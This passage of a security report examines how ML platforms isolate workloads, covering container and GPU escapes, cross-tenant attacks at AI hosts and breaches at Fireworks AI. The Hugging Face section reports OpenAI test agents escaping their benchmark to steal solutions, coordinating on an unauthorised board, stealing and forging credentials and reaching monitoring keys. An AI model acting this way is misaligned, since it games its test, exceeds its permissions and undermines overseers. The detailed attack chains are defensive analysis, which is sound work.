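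Google, AWS and Microsoft have all described some of this behaviour as intended. They argue that the customer decides who may submit jobs, who may write to storage and which identity a job uses. Google Cloud warns that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than a user needs, and recommends custom roles instead. Microsoft similarly holds that if storage access counts as access to the machine, the customer should grant it with the same care.

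Providers have a practical reason to make default roles broad. A training job has to read data, and the provider can't know in advance which bucket holds it, so a default role with no data access would make many first training jobs fail. Aqua Security acknowledged that developers often create broad roles to avoid breaking things or to save users from selecting each bucket.

Researchers answer that customers never chose most of these permissions. Orca Security said that its attack worked under default, supported settings and reached a key vault outside the workspace, beyond the boundary Microsoft had described. Shparaga and Hasson noted that service agents are largely invisible to the customers whose data they can read. Unit 42 said that documenting a behaviour doesn't make its security implications obvious.

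The providers' changes partly support the researchers. AWS narrowed its default role and Microsoft stopped running scripts directly from storage, even though both had described their services as working normally. Microsoft also treats some gains in permissions on its platform as unintended. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a separate flaw in Azure's ML machines that let an authorised user gain extra privileges, and cites Microsoft's security advisory.

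The argument that customers set the permissions is strongest for custom training jobs, which exist to run the user's code. It is weakest for the Ray clusters, because an administrator who assigns a role called Viewer intends to prevent changes and can't be expected to know that the role allows someone to overwrite the company's data.

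## Attacks staged by researchers on the boundary between workloads

The attacks on managed platforms mostly used permissions that worked as designed. When two workloads run on the same hardware, an intruder can sometimes cross between them without such permissions, by exploiting a flaw in the boundary that separates them. The calculation for design C gave that boundary an invented 10% chance of failing. Researchers have broken several kinds of boundary since 2024, so the real chance isn't zero, but their tests, like those on managed platforms, don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

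### From namespaces to separate accounts

A Kubernetes namespace gives the weakest separation. It divides names and access rules, but containers from two namespaces can run on the same node. Containers also limit what a program can see and use, but they rely on the node's shared kernel to enforce those limits.

Google's gVisor runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This kernel handles most of the container's requests, so flaws in the host's kernel are harder to reach. Firecracker and Kata Containers run each workload in a small virtual machine, so the main barrier is the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. A full virtual machine can also have its own GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training and inference.

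| Boundary | What the workloads still share | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes namespace | nodes, network and cluster software | an access rule or a network rule |
| Ordinary container | the node's kernel and the tools that start containers | the kernel, those tools or the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | the host's kernel, behind a filter, and the same tools | gVisor, or a tool that works outside it |
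| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | the hardware and the hypervisor | the hypervisor or an emulated device |
| Full virtual machine with its own GPU | the rest of the machine and the hypervisor | the hypervisor, or the hardware that confines the GPU |
| Dedicated node | network, storage and cluster software | a credential or service that covers the whole cluster |
| Separate cloud account and network | the provider, the administrators and any deliberate links | an administrator's login, a link or the provider itself |

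The order is approximate. For example, a program that escapes its container on a dedicated node finds no other workloads to attack, but it may find the node's cluster credentials, which a virtual machine would have protected.

### Container escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit

A container can't use a GPU until a program on the host connects it to the device and the driver's files. On many AI platforms that program is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. It runs with high permissions before the container's restrictions have all taken effect, and it handles files from the container image, the package from which the container starts. Wiz, a cloud security company, twice found ways for a malicious image to misuse the toolkit.

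The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked a file's location and used it a moment later. In between, a malicious image could change what was there and make the toolkit mount the host's whole file system in the container. This access was initially read-only, but the intruder could then ask the host's container software to start a new container with full permissions.

CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 as affected, along with versions up to 24.6.1 of the GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit on clusters. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete and could be bypassed. Toolkit version 1.17.4 fixed both the original flaw and the bypass.

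gVisor didn't stop this attack. It filters a container's requests to the kernel, whereas the toolkit made its mistake on the host, outside the filter. Wiz confirmed that a container under gVisor could gain access to the host's files, although the last step to full control needed adjusting on some Linux systems.

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described another escape, CVE-2025-23266, in toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1. A setup step that ran on the host with full permissions took its environment variables from the container image, so whoever built the image could use them to run code on the host. NVIDIA's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quoted, listed "data tampering" and "information disclosure" among the possible results. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8 and told customers who couldn't upgrade how to turn the step off.

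Both attacks require only that somebody runs the attacker's image. A bank that builds its training jobs on public images could therefore be at risk even if its hosts can't be reached from the internet. If the training job and the inference endpoint were containers on one node, the intruder could take the endpoint's files and tokens without going through the model registry. Separate virtual machines would have contained both attacks, because each machine would run its own copy of the toolkit. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, rather than relying on containers alone.

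There is little evidence on whether attackers used these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the 2025 flaw in its addition to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, but it made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details.

### Crossing between customers at AI hosts

Wiz has also tested companies that run models for many customers on shared infrastructure. In 2024 it published results from Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. At each company the researchers started as ordinary customers, and none of the attack paths they described required a kernel flaw.

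Wiz uploaded a pickle model to Hugging Face, whose inference service ran the model's code in a container. The container could query the node's metadata service and obtain the node's identity. The researchers used that identity to list the workloads in the cluster and read secrets that would have let them move further. Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

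Hugging Face also hosts small applications. These ran in well-isolated containers, but the process that built them could overwrite other customers' images in a shared registry. Wiz recommended that even internal registries require a login and limit who can write to them. A release job needs the same protection because it also writes what production will run.

Replicate had given Wiz's container no Kubernetes service account and no special access to the node. But the container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container, which had already logged in to a queue of customers' requests and results. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers sent their own instructions through the neighbour's session, which let them read and change a prediction. They planned the test around a second account of their own to avoid touching other customers' data. Replicate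 fixed the problem promptly after Wiz reported it in January 2024.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, later found another route to the queue. They used the 2024 toolkit flaw to escape from a container at Replicate and found the queue's password on the node. Running each customer's container in its own virtual machine would have blocked this second route, and a separate queue for each customer would have limited the damage from both routes.

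Ben-Sasson and Riancho, who work for Wiz, used the same flaw at Paperspace, DigitalOcean's AI hosting service. The node they escaped to held credentials for a cluster of 727 nodes, and those credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. Dedicated nodes for each customer would not have been enough, because the credentials worked throughout the cluster. Paperspace needed to narrow the node's credentials or give each customer a separate cluster.

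Wiz's *SAPwned* is the closest of these cases to an attack from the training side. The researchers submitted a normal training job to AI Core, SAP's managed ML platform. SAP's rules prevented the job from running with full permissions, and a network filter blocked its access to internal systems. However, the rules let the job run as the filter's own user, whose traffic the filter didn't restrict.

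Several internal systems then accepted the job's connections without a login, including six file stores that held customers' code and training data. Another could install software anywhere on the cluster, and the researchers used it to become cluster administrators. They could then read the credentials that customers had given SAP for their accounts at other cloud providers. SAP made its first fix in February 2024. Wiz found two ways around it 12 days later, and SAP fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May. Requiring a login on each internal system would have stopped most of the attack, and giving each customer a separate cluster and network would have confined the rest to one customer's share of the platform.

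Wiz reported that no SAP or Replicate customers had lost data. Wiz doesn't say how many hosts it tested without success, so its results can't show what share of AI hosts had such weaknesses, even in 2024.

### Flaws in inference servers

An intruder may not need to rent space on the platform, because flaws in inference servers can let outsiders take over an endpoint. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source program for serving models, that let an attacker with no login turn a minor information leak into full control of the server. The record *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the main flaw's severity as 8.1 out of 10.

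Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a Triton flaw that researchers brought to the hacking contest Pwn2Own. An attacker who combines it with other flaws can run code as root, the Linux account with full permissions.

vLLM, a widely used server for large language models, had a comparable flaw in the part that accepts images. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an invalid image produced an error message that revealed part of the server's memory layout. Operating systems randomise this layout to make attacks harder, and the leak reduced about four billion possibilities to about eight. An attacker could then exploit a separate flaw in the software that decodes images and video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the problem critical and lists three of the company's AI products among those it can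 affect.

Other vLLM flaws let a model run code that the operator had not agreed to run. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* describes a version that loaded Python code from a model's repository without checking whether the operator had chosen to trust it. The code ran as the server started, before any requests arrived. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* covers two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, for which vLLM ignored an operator's explicit refusal to run such code. In NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), running Python in its optimised mode removed the security check.

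| Flaw | Versions affected | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 | before 25.07 | to send requests, with no login |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | to send images or video |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | influence over the model's files |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | before 0.22.0 | a malicious model that the operator loads in optimised mode |

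Stronger isolation would have limited what an intruder could do after each of these takeovers, but it wouldn't have prevented any of them, since the endpoint has to accept requests and load models. On the example platform, an intruder in the endpoint can reach three resources if the endpoint has its own virtual machine and account, and possibly much more if it shares a node with training. The model-loading flaws also affect design C, because its ban on code in model files works only if it covers the whole repository, including any Python files that come with the weights.

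### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

Much of an NVIDIA GPU's driver runs in the kernel with full control of the machine. All the containers on a node use the same driver, so each can send input to privileged code that the others depend on. GPUs also have direct memory access, so they can read and write main memory without going through the processor. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts them to approved areas, but the driver has to approve some areas to exchange messages with the GPU.

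Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked both the GPU's memory and its driver in *GPUBreach*. They used Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Their program ran without special permissions on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies rent out. It changed a bit in its own page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and this gave it access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers copied other programs' secret keys and the weights of language models. They also changed a single instruction in a common mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to zero.

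Lin and colleagues then took control of the host. The GPU wrote false values into an area of main memory it was approved to use, and the driver used them without checking their size, which corrupted the kernel's own data. The IOMMU couldn't prevent this because the GPU had stayed within that area. They recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted.

Giving each customer a whole GPU would protect the other customers' GPU memory, but the attack on the host also works when the GPU has only one user. If a virtual machine controls the GPU, the driver runs inside that machine, so the same attack should give the intruder control of the virtual machine but not the host.

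GPUBreach works only if the GPU's memory error correction is off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out GPUs with it off by default, probably because it takes up some memory and can slow the GPU. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the primary defence against Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then defeated that defence. They concentrated memory accesses on the rows next to the target and changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four GPU models, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. Error correction on these GPUs repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but can miss three. Attackers could also use detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it shut down. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team showed that an attacker could still gain extra privileges, or crash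 the GPU about once an hour.

The researchers told NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Both attacks used workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The GPUBreach team did not test server GPUs, which usually run large models and use HBM memory instead, and knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on them.

### Partitioned GPUs and shared caches

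Many server GPUs support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a form of sharing with stronger isolation. According to *Flex-MIG* (2025), MIG can divide an NVIDIA A100 into up to seven instances, each with its own computing units, cache and slice of memory. Under the older Multi-Process Service, workloads share the cache and memory. GPUBreach works under Multi-Process Service, and Lin and colleagues list its effect on MIG as unknown.

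MIG doesn't divide every part of the system, however. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a CPU to a GPU. The GPU counts how often it uses each area of main memory, and the driver moves frequently used areas into the GPU's own memory. All MIG instances share a pool of counters and a driver, so a program can learn about its neighbours by timing its own memory transfers.

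An ordinary user in one instance could identify the language model running in another with about 90% accuracy or better. The user could also estimate a prompt's length with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or word fragments), but the attack didn't reveal the prompt's text. Two cooperating programs in different instances could pass about 8,500 bits per second between them. At that speed, a compromised training job without network access could send a 256-bit key to the other program in about 0.03 seconds.

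NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink, and that customers on a machine with several GH200s can still affect one another's timing through the shared driver. Leaking which model is active matters little to a bank that runs only its own workloads, but it matters more to a host whose customers compete with one another. Giving each customer a whole GH200 may not be enough for such a host, and a dedicated node with its own driver would be safer.

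Dividing the hardware doesn't prevent leaks that come from sharing inside the inference server. A language-model server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value cache. If a new request begins with the same text, the server reuses the results and responds sooner. A customer can therefore test guesses about other people's prompts by measuring response times. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites work showing that malicious customers can reconstruct private prompts through shared caches. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this, but the server would have to repeat some work.

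There is better evidence for the leaks than for the remedies. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks.

### A separate cluster for sensitive data

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre that gives each ordinary research project a namespace in a common Kubernetes cluster. Access rules limit members to their own project's resources. The centre considers this insufficient for medical research with identifiable patient records, and is developing what it calls trusted computing environments for that work.

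Each environment is a dedicated cluster on its own virtual network, with rules that block connections to other customers and to the rest of the platform. The institution that owns the data runs all the software, including the login system and the model servers. It also holds the keys to its encrypted storage, so the centre, which provides the machines, can't read the data. Traffic still crosses the centre's physical network, and encryption protects it on the way in and out.

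A dedicated cluster for each customer would have blocked the routes that Wiz used to reach other customers at SAP and DigitalOcean, since an administrator of one cluster has no authority over another. But a dedicated cluster doesn't separate an institution's own training from its inference, so the institution has to do that inside the cluster.

The centre's ordinary platform keeps training and inference mostly apart. Training runs under Slurm, a scheduler for supercomputers, and inference runs under Kubernetes. In the current design for fine-tuning, services on the Kubernetes side can start training only by submitting jobs that use predefined scripts, much as OpenSSH's unprivileged process can make only a few fixed requests. The centre hasn't yet decided how the two sides will share storage. Connecting the supercomputer's file system directly to the Kubernetes nodes would give fast access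 to large data sets, but Conciatore and colleagues warn that it would make access control and isolation harder.

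## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and spread from one data-processing program to several clusters. Their route resembled attacks researchers had staged elsewhere, but nobody had consented to this intrusion, and the permissions involved belonged to a working company.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can find and exploit software flaws, when they escaped the isolated test environment. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which they expected to find on its servers.

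Hugging Face's main account of the intrusion is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the number of recovered actions as about 17,600. The daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a digest of the account by the technology company noze, add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Hugging Face's online replay, also titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. This total overstates the number of steps taken inside the company, because 4,914 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into Hugging Face.

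OpenAI has published its own technical report, which fills in other times.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | first recovered action, outside Hugging Face | noze |
| 11 July, 04:38 | a worker returns its own configuration, including credentials | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | agents run their first command on a worker | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 19:53 | agents create a workload that gives them full control of a node | noze |
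| 11 July, 21:23 | agents add the node to the company's private network | noze |
| 11 July, 22:43 | a stolen credential gives administrator rights on several clusters | noze |
| 13 July, 00:50 | agents download private source code | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access | noze |

OpenAI estimates that the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to administrator and node-level access across several clusters. The table is consistent with that estimate. The agents stole the credential about six and a half hours after the first command, and by early on Sunday 12 July they had also started workloads in two connected clusters.

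### From a dataset to the worker's secrets

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. The agents needed only ordinary user accounts to reach the workers. They found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the site, and uploaded datasets of their own.

The first flaw the agents used let a dataset make the worker read files on its own machine and return their contents. According to noze, a filter restricted which remote addresses a dataset could name but didn't cover local files. The agents obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held production credentials. This was another case of the confused deputy, because the worker used its own access to read files that an outsider had chosen. About 11 hours later, the agents exploited a second flaw that let a dataset run code on the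 worker.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described both flaws as ways to run code. The later account corrected this, and OpenAI agrees that the first flaw only disclosed files. The correction affects the remedy, because stronger isolation around the worker would not have stopped the first theft. The secrets were already inside the worker, so the agents didn't have to break out of it to get them.

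Hugging Face had not separated untrusted input from production credentials. It fixed both flaws, but a worker that reads complicated files from strangers will probably have others. A more lasting fix is to give the worker no credentials that are useful elsewhere, as OpenSSH does with the process that handles network traffic.

### From the worker to the node

The worker could also query the metadata service, which gave the agents temporary credentials for the worker's node. Wiz had used this route in its 2024 test of Hugging Face's inference system, so the company had some warning, but the dataset workers still had access in July 2026. Hugging Face has since blocked the metadata service for every workload in the cluster, according to noze.

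The node's credentials covered only that node and its workload, so when one agent tried to use them to list resources across the cluster and read its secrets, Kubernetes denied the requests. Other agents got further by requesting service-account tokens. One of them used such tokens and the node's management program to enter a workload that already had high permissions, and from there took full control of the node.

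The node's direct permissions were fairly narrow, but an intruder could use them to obtain the permissions of other workloads on the node. The platform lacked separation between workloads, since one that processed strangers' files shared a node with another that could control the machine. Running the dataset workers on their own nodes, away from privileged workloads, would have removed that step from the attack.

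The agents then spread to other machines. According to noze, they kept a self-restarting set of workloads running on 11 nodes. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 workers. The two figures are compatible because one node can hold several workers. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened its admission controls, the rules that determine which workloads a cluster will start. Such rules can block workloads that request full permissions or access to the node's disk.

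### One credential for several clusters

The most damaging credential belonged to a connector, a program that links clusters to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to them. An agent used a compromised worker's service-account token to read the connector's secret. The connector's account was in a built-in Kubernetes group with full administrator rights, which noze attributes to a provisioning error. Hugging Face used the connector across several internal clusters.

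Three weaknesses combined in this intrusion: a worker's service account could read a secret it didn't need, the connector had more rights than it needed, and one credential worked across many clusters. Fixing any one would have limited the damage. If the worker's account had been unable to read the secret, the agents would have needed another route to it. If the connector had held narrower rights, the stolen credential would have exposed less and allowed no changes. A separate credential for each cluster would have confined the loss to one cluster.

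Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Revoking a credential locks out anyone who copied it, but a replacement with the same permissions, stored in the same place, would be just as useful to a later intruder.

It's less certain how much control the agents had over each cluster. Noze describes administrator access on several. In OpenAI's account, the agent listed about 54 destinations through the connector and had administrator-level access to read one cluster's inventory. OpenAI also says the privileged workload that the agents created in another cluster gave them access to the machine beneath it. Both accounts support the claim that the intrusion crossed cluster boundaries, but they don't establish that the agents could change everything in every cluster.

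### Keys to the network and the source code

Once they controlled a node, the agents read a production secret store containing 136 keys, according to Tailscale, whose software runs Hugging Face's private network. One was a reusable key for adding automated test machines to that network. The agents used it to connect an outside machine they controlled, which let them bypass the network restrictions on Hugging Face's source code.

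Tailscale says they used the key to enroll 181 machines, while noze says they reached 181 machines that were already enrolled. Tailscale's version would mean that the key had no effective limit on its use, and noze's that the network let a test machine contact far too many others. Either way, nobody exploited a flaw in Tailscale's software. Tailscale argues that such a long-lived key didn't need to exist, and recommends short-lived credentials or a proxy that adds the credential to a request without showing it to the program. It sells a proxy of this kind, so it has an interest in recommending one, but its diagnosis fits the other stages of the attack.

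The cluster's secrets also included a signing key, which let the agents make valid identity tokens instead of stealing them. One agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Short expiry times give little protection against this, since an intruder with the key can keep making new tokens until the key is replaced. OpenSSH's monitor avoids the problem by never releasing its key.

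Another stolen key gave write access to private source code. The agents changed one private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered the repository's automated tests, which run code. The change was never merged or released. Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. The review most likely covered only what remained afterwards, since OpenAI says the branch no longer exists.

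A program that processes uploaded datasets does not need access to source code, but this one gained it through a chain of secrets, each stored where the holder of the previous one could read it.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system.

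Other customer-facing models, datasets, applications and software packages were unaffected. Hugging Face checked that its published packages and container images still matched their expected digests, short values that change if a file changes. According to noze, the agents read the dataset server's internal database but never wrote to it, and network records rule out bulk copying from it.

The agents' aims may have protected the public models from tampering as much as the company's defences did. The agents wanted test solutions and had no use for a poisoned model. An intruder who wanted to tamper with models would have looked for different credentials, and the incident doesn't show whether the separation around the model files would have stopped them. It is therefore weak evidence about the path from training to inference, but much stronger evidence about how far an intruder can get from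 data preparation, the earliest stage of an ML platform.

It also doesn't show how much each fix would help. The agents tried thousands of things, and when one route failed they often found another, as with the node's credentials. Blocking the metadata service closes a route they used, but perhaps they would have got in by a slower one. Slowing them down would still have helped, because the defenders were also short of time. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority. Serious alerts at Hugging Face now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

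Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its engineers think a person could have used the same weaknesses, only more slowly. The permissions involved support this view. Apart from the flaws in dataset processing, the intrusion relied mostly on valid credentials whose configured permissions allowed the access.

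### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI and Hugging Face wrote most of the record of the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account, so agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than if they had written separately. They did reach some matching findings independently. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

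The best-known outside review is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a contractor for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They confirmed that the agents had coordinated a multi-day hack through an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents and that the reviewers spent six days on site. The reviewers were at OpenAI to study the agents' conduct, so their review contains little about how Hugging Face had set its permissions.

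Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, comes closer to checking the events inside Hugging Face. Using public evidence that the agents had left behind, its researchers found that the agents had mapped the company's Kubernetes cluster, turned its workers into reusable infrastructure and searched its internal messages for information about their test. This supports the main outline of the intrusion, but the details of the connector's rights and the findings about what was unaffected still rest mainly on Hugging Face's own account.

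OpenAI and Hugging Face also hired outside security specialists. OpenAI named CrowdStrike among the firms that helped validate its key findings, but these firms were working for the companies involved.

The logs were hard to analyse because the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets investigators eventually found. Hugging Face used a language model on its own machines to decode most of the rest. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that responders also had to sort through agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. The reconstruction is unusually detailed but covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

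One incident also cannot show how often such intrusions happen. Few attackers in July 2026 had hundreds of cooperating agents running on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, and fewer still would have used them to get test answers. Ordinary criminals might have been slower, quieter or more destructive. Intruders also breached other AI hosting companies in October 2026, but the Hugging Face case provides the most detail about identities and permissions.

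### OpenAI's plan for its research infrastructure

Separation was also weak at OpenAI, where training and evaluation ran in the same research container service and many workloads had used one shared credential for an internal store of software packages. One agent put an altered container image in that store under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the image, but the route resembles the one from the training job to the endpoint on the example platform.

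On 19 July, agents took control of a node in the research environment and then of its cluster. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. This is consistent with a working separation between research and production, but these agents, too, were pursuing test answers rather than customer data.

OpenAI has planned its new architecture on the assumption that an intruder may take over any single workload, service or node. The research workloads had no direct internet connection but could reach shared services that had one. OpenAI is now limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations and looking for both direct and indirect routes to the internet. High-risk workloads may get internet content only from a service that supplies stored copies. Separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls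 are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network rules.

The second part is confined execution, which requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions around each machine and another around the cluster. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. Virtual machines would be of limited use if they could all write to the same package store.

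The third is independence between controls, so that one failure doesn't disable the rest. The theft of the monitoring credentials shows why this is hard. A cluster administrator who can read the monitoring system's keys may be able to interfere with that system. OpenAI plans to add sensors on the host machines and decoys that trigger an alert when an intruder touches them. It also plans to have its own models regularly test the boundaries by attacking them.

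Some of these measures took effect immediately. On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the research container service to run in a small virtual machine and initially blocked all their outbound network access. It later removed the package store from the service. Other measures, including tools to halt evaluations across the company, were unfinished when OpenAI described them. Research jobs still need outside software and data, so OpenAI allows some of them to fetch live internet content case by case, and each exception adds a network path that needs checking.

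## Breaches of AI hosting companies, including Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a Californian company that trains and serves open models for other businesses, had two security incidents in October 2026. Intruders took customers' keys, parts of their datasets and some unfinished model weights. Some customers had given Fireworks credentials for their own systems, and intruders used these to reach data at other companies. At least 11 other hosting companies reported breaches within about a month.

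Most of the known causes of these breaches involve stolen credentials. No published report describes an intruder moving from training systems to inference systems because a company had failed to separate them.

### The two incidents

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder used them to access a limited number of customer accounts and read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. According to David's (2026) summary of the company's first bulletin in *Fireworks AI Breach*, these variables held access keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

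The excessive permission here was probably the right to read secrets across customer accounts. A narrower design would release each secret only to the job that needs it. But Fireworks hasn't said whose credentials these were or what they were for, so we can't tell whether their owner needed that right.

The second incident began at an outside cloud provider where Fireworks kept research and development machines. The provider had its own security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach the development machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to Fireworks' 9 November update, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

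Fireworks hasn't disclosed which identity the workload ran under. But a program on a development machine led to the exposure of customer data, so there must have been some path from that machine to the data. This is weak isolation between environments, and the fix is to keep customer data and the credentials for it out of reach of development machines. The exposure doesn't show that training and inference shared an account or a machine.

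Fireworks links the attacks to a criminal group that resells access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) says the site couldn't check this claim.

### What the intruders took from Fireworks

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. The November update, which followed an investigation with Unit 42, described much wider losses. The most detailed account of it is by 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The intruders had accessed:

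- descriptions of customers' resources, such as names, identifiers and creation dates
- billing details, including addresses, invoices, balances and records of use, but not payment card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store
- for a small number of customers, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights.

Some of these losses may date from 24 October, after the first bulletin. Accounts of the update don't make clear which incident exposed the datasets and weights.

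Fireworks reported no impact on its inference service, its Training SDK (a toolkit for customers' own training code) or a product called Nexus. According to 杨, these products keep no customer data by default, and Fireworks found no evidence that prompts, outputs or inference traffic had leaked. That is reassuring for customers, but it is weak evidence of how well Fireworks had isolated its endpoints, because an intruder who got into a service that stores no customer data would find no old prompts to copy.

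УНН's *Стартап Fireworks AI, який підтримує Nvidia, зламали вдруге за кілька тижнів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the number of files accessed in the tens of thousands. This larger figure comes only from the press, and the fuller accounts of the bulletin don't include it.

Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed excess high-level permissions, and took steps to stop the intruders from creating new credentials. It also restricted the network paths between systems. The company hasn't said whether the intruders used any of the accounts that had excess permissions.

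Fireworks then moved the training jobs on its Fireworks Lab product to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves for batch inference and training. The Training SDK stayed available. These changes should reduce what an intruder in a training job can reach, but Fireworks hasn't described the old arrangement in enough detail to show by how much.

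### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to serve open models inside its product and to run classification jobs for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The stolen data came from the classification jobs. Notion (2026) found that the data included transcripts of chats with Notion AI and that the theft affected less than 1% of workspaces.

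Most of the affected workspaces' transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and did not include the results of tools the AI had used. Removing this information limited the harm, but the transcripts could still contain passwords that people had pasted into a chat. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had shared in chats.

Notion's timeline also shows how slowly the extent of a supplier's breach can become clear:

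| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which dataset the intruders accessed |
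| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers |

Disconnecting from Fireworks and deleting the data prevented further theft but couldn't undo the copying. Sending Fireworks less data, or deleting it after each job, would have helped more. The intruders did not use a stolen key to enter Notion's own systems. The data was already at Fireworks, so Notion's internal separation did not affect the loss.

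### Uber's separate environment

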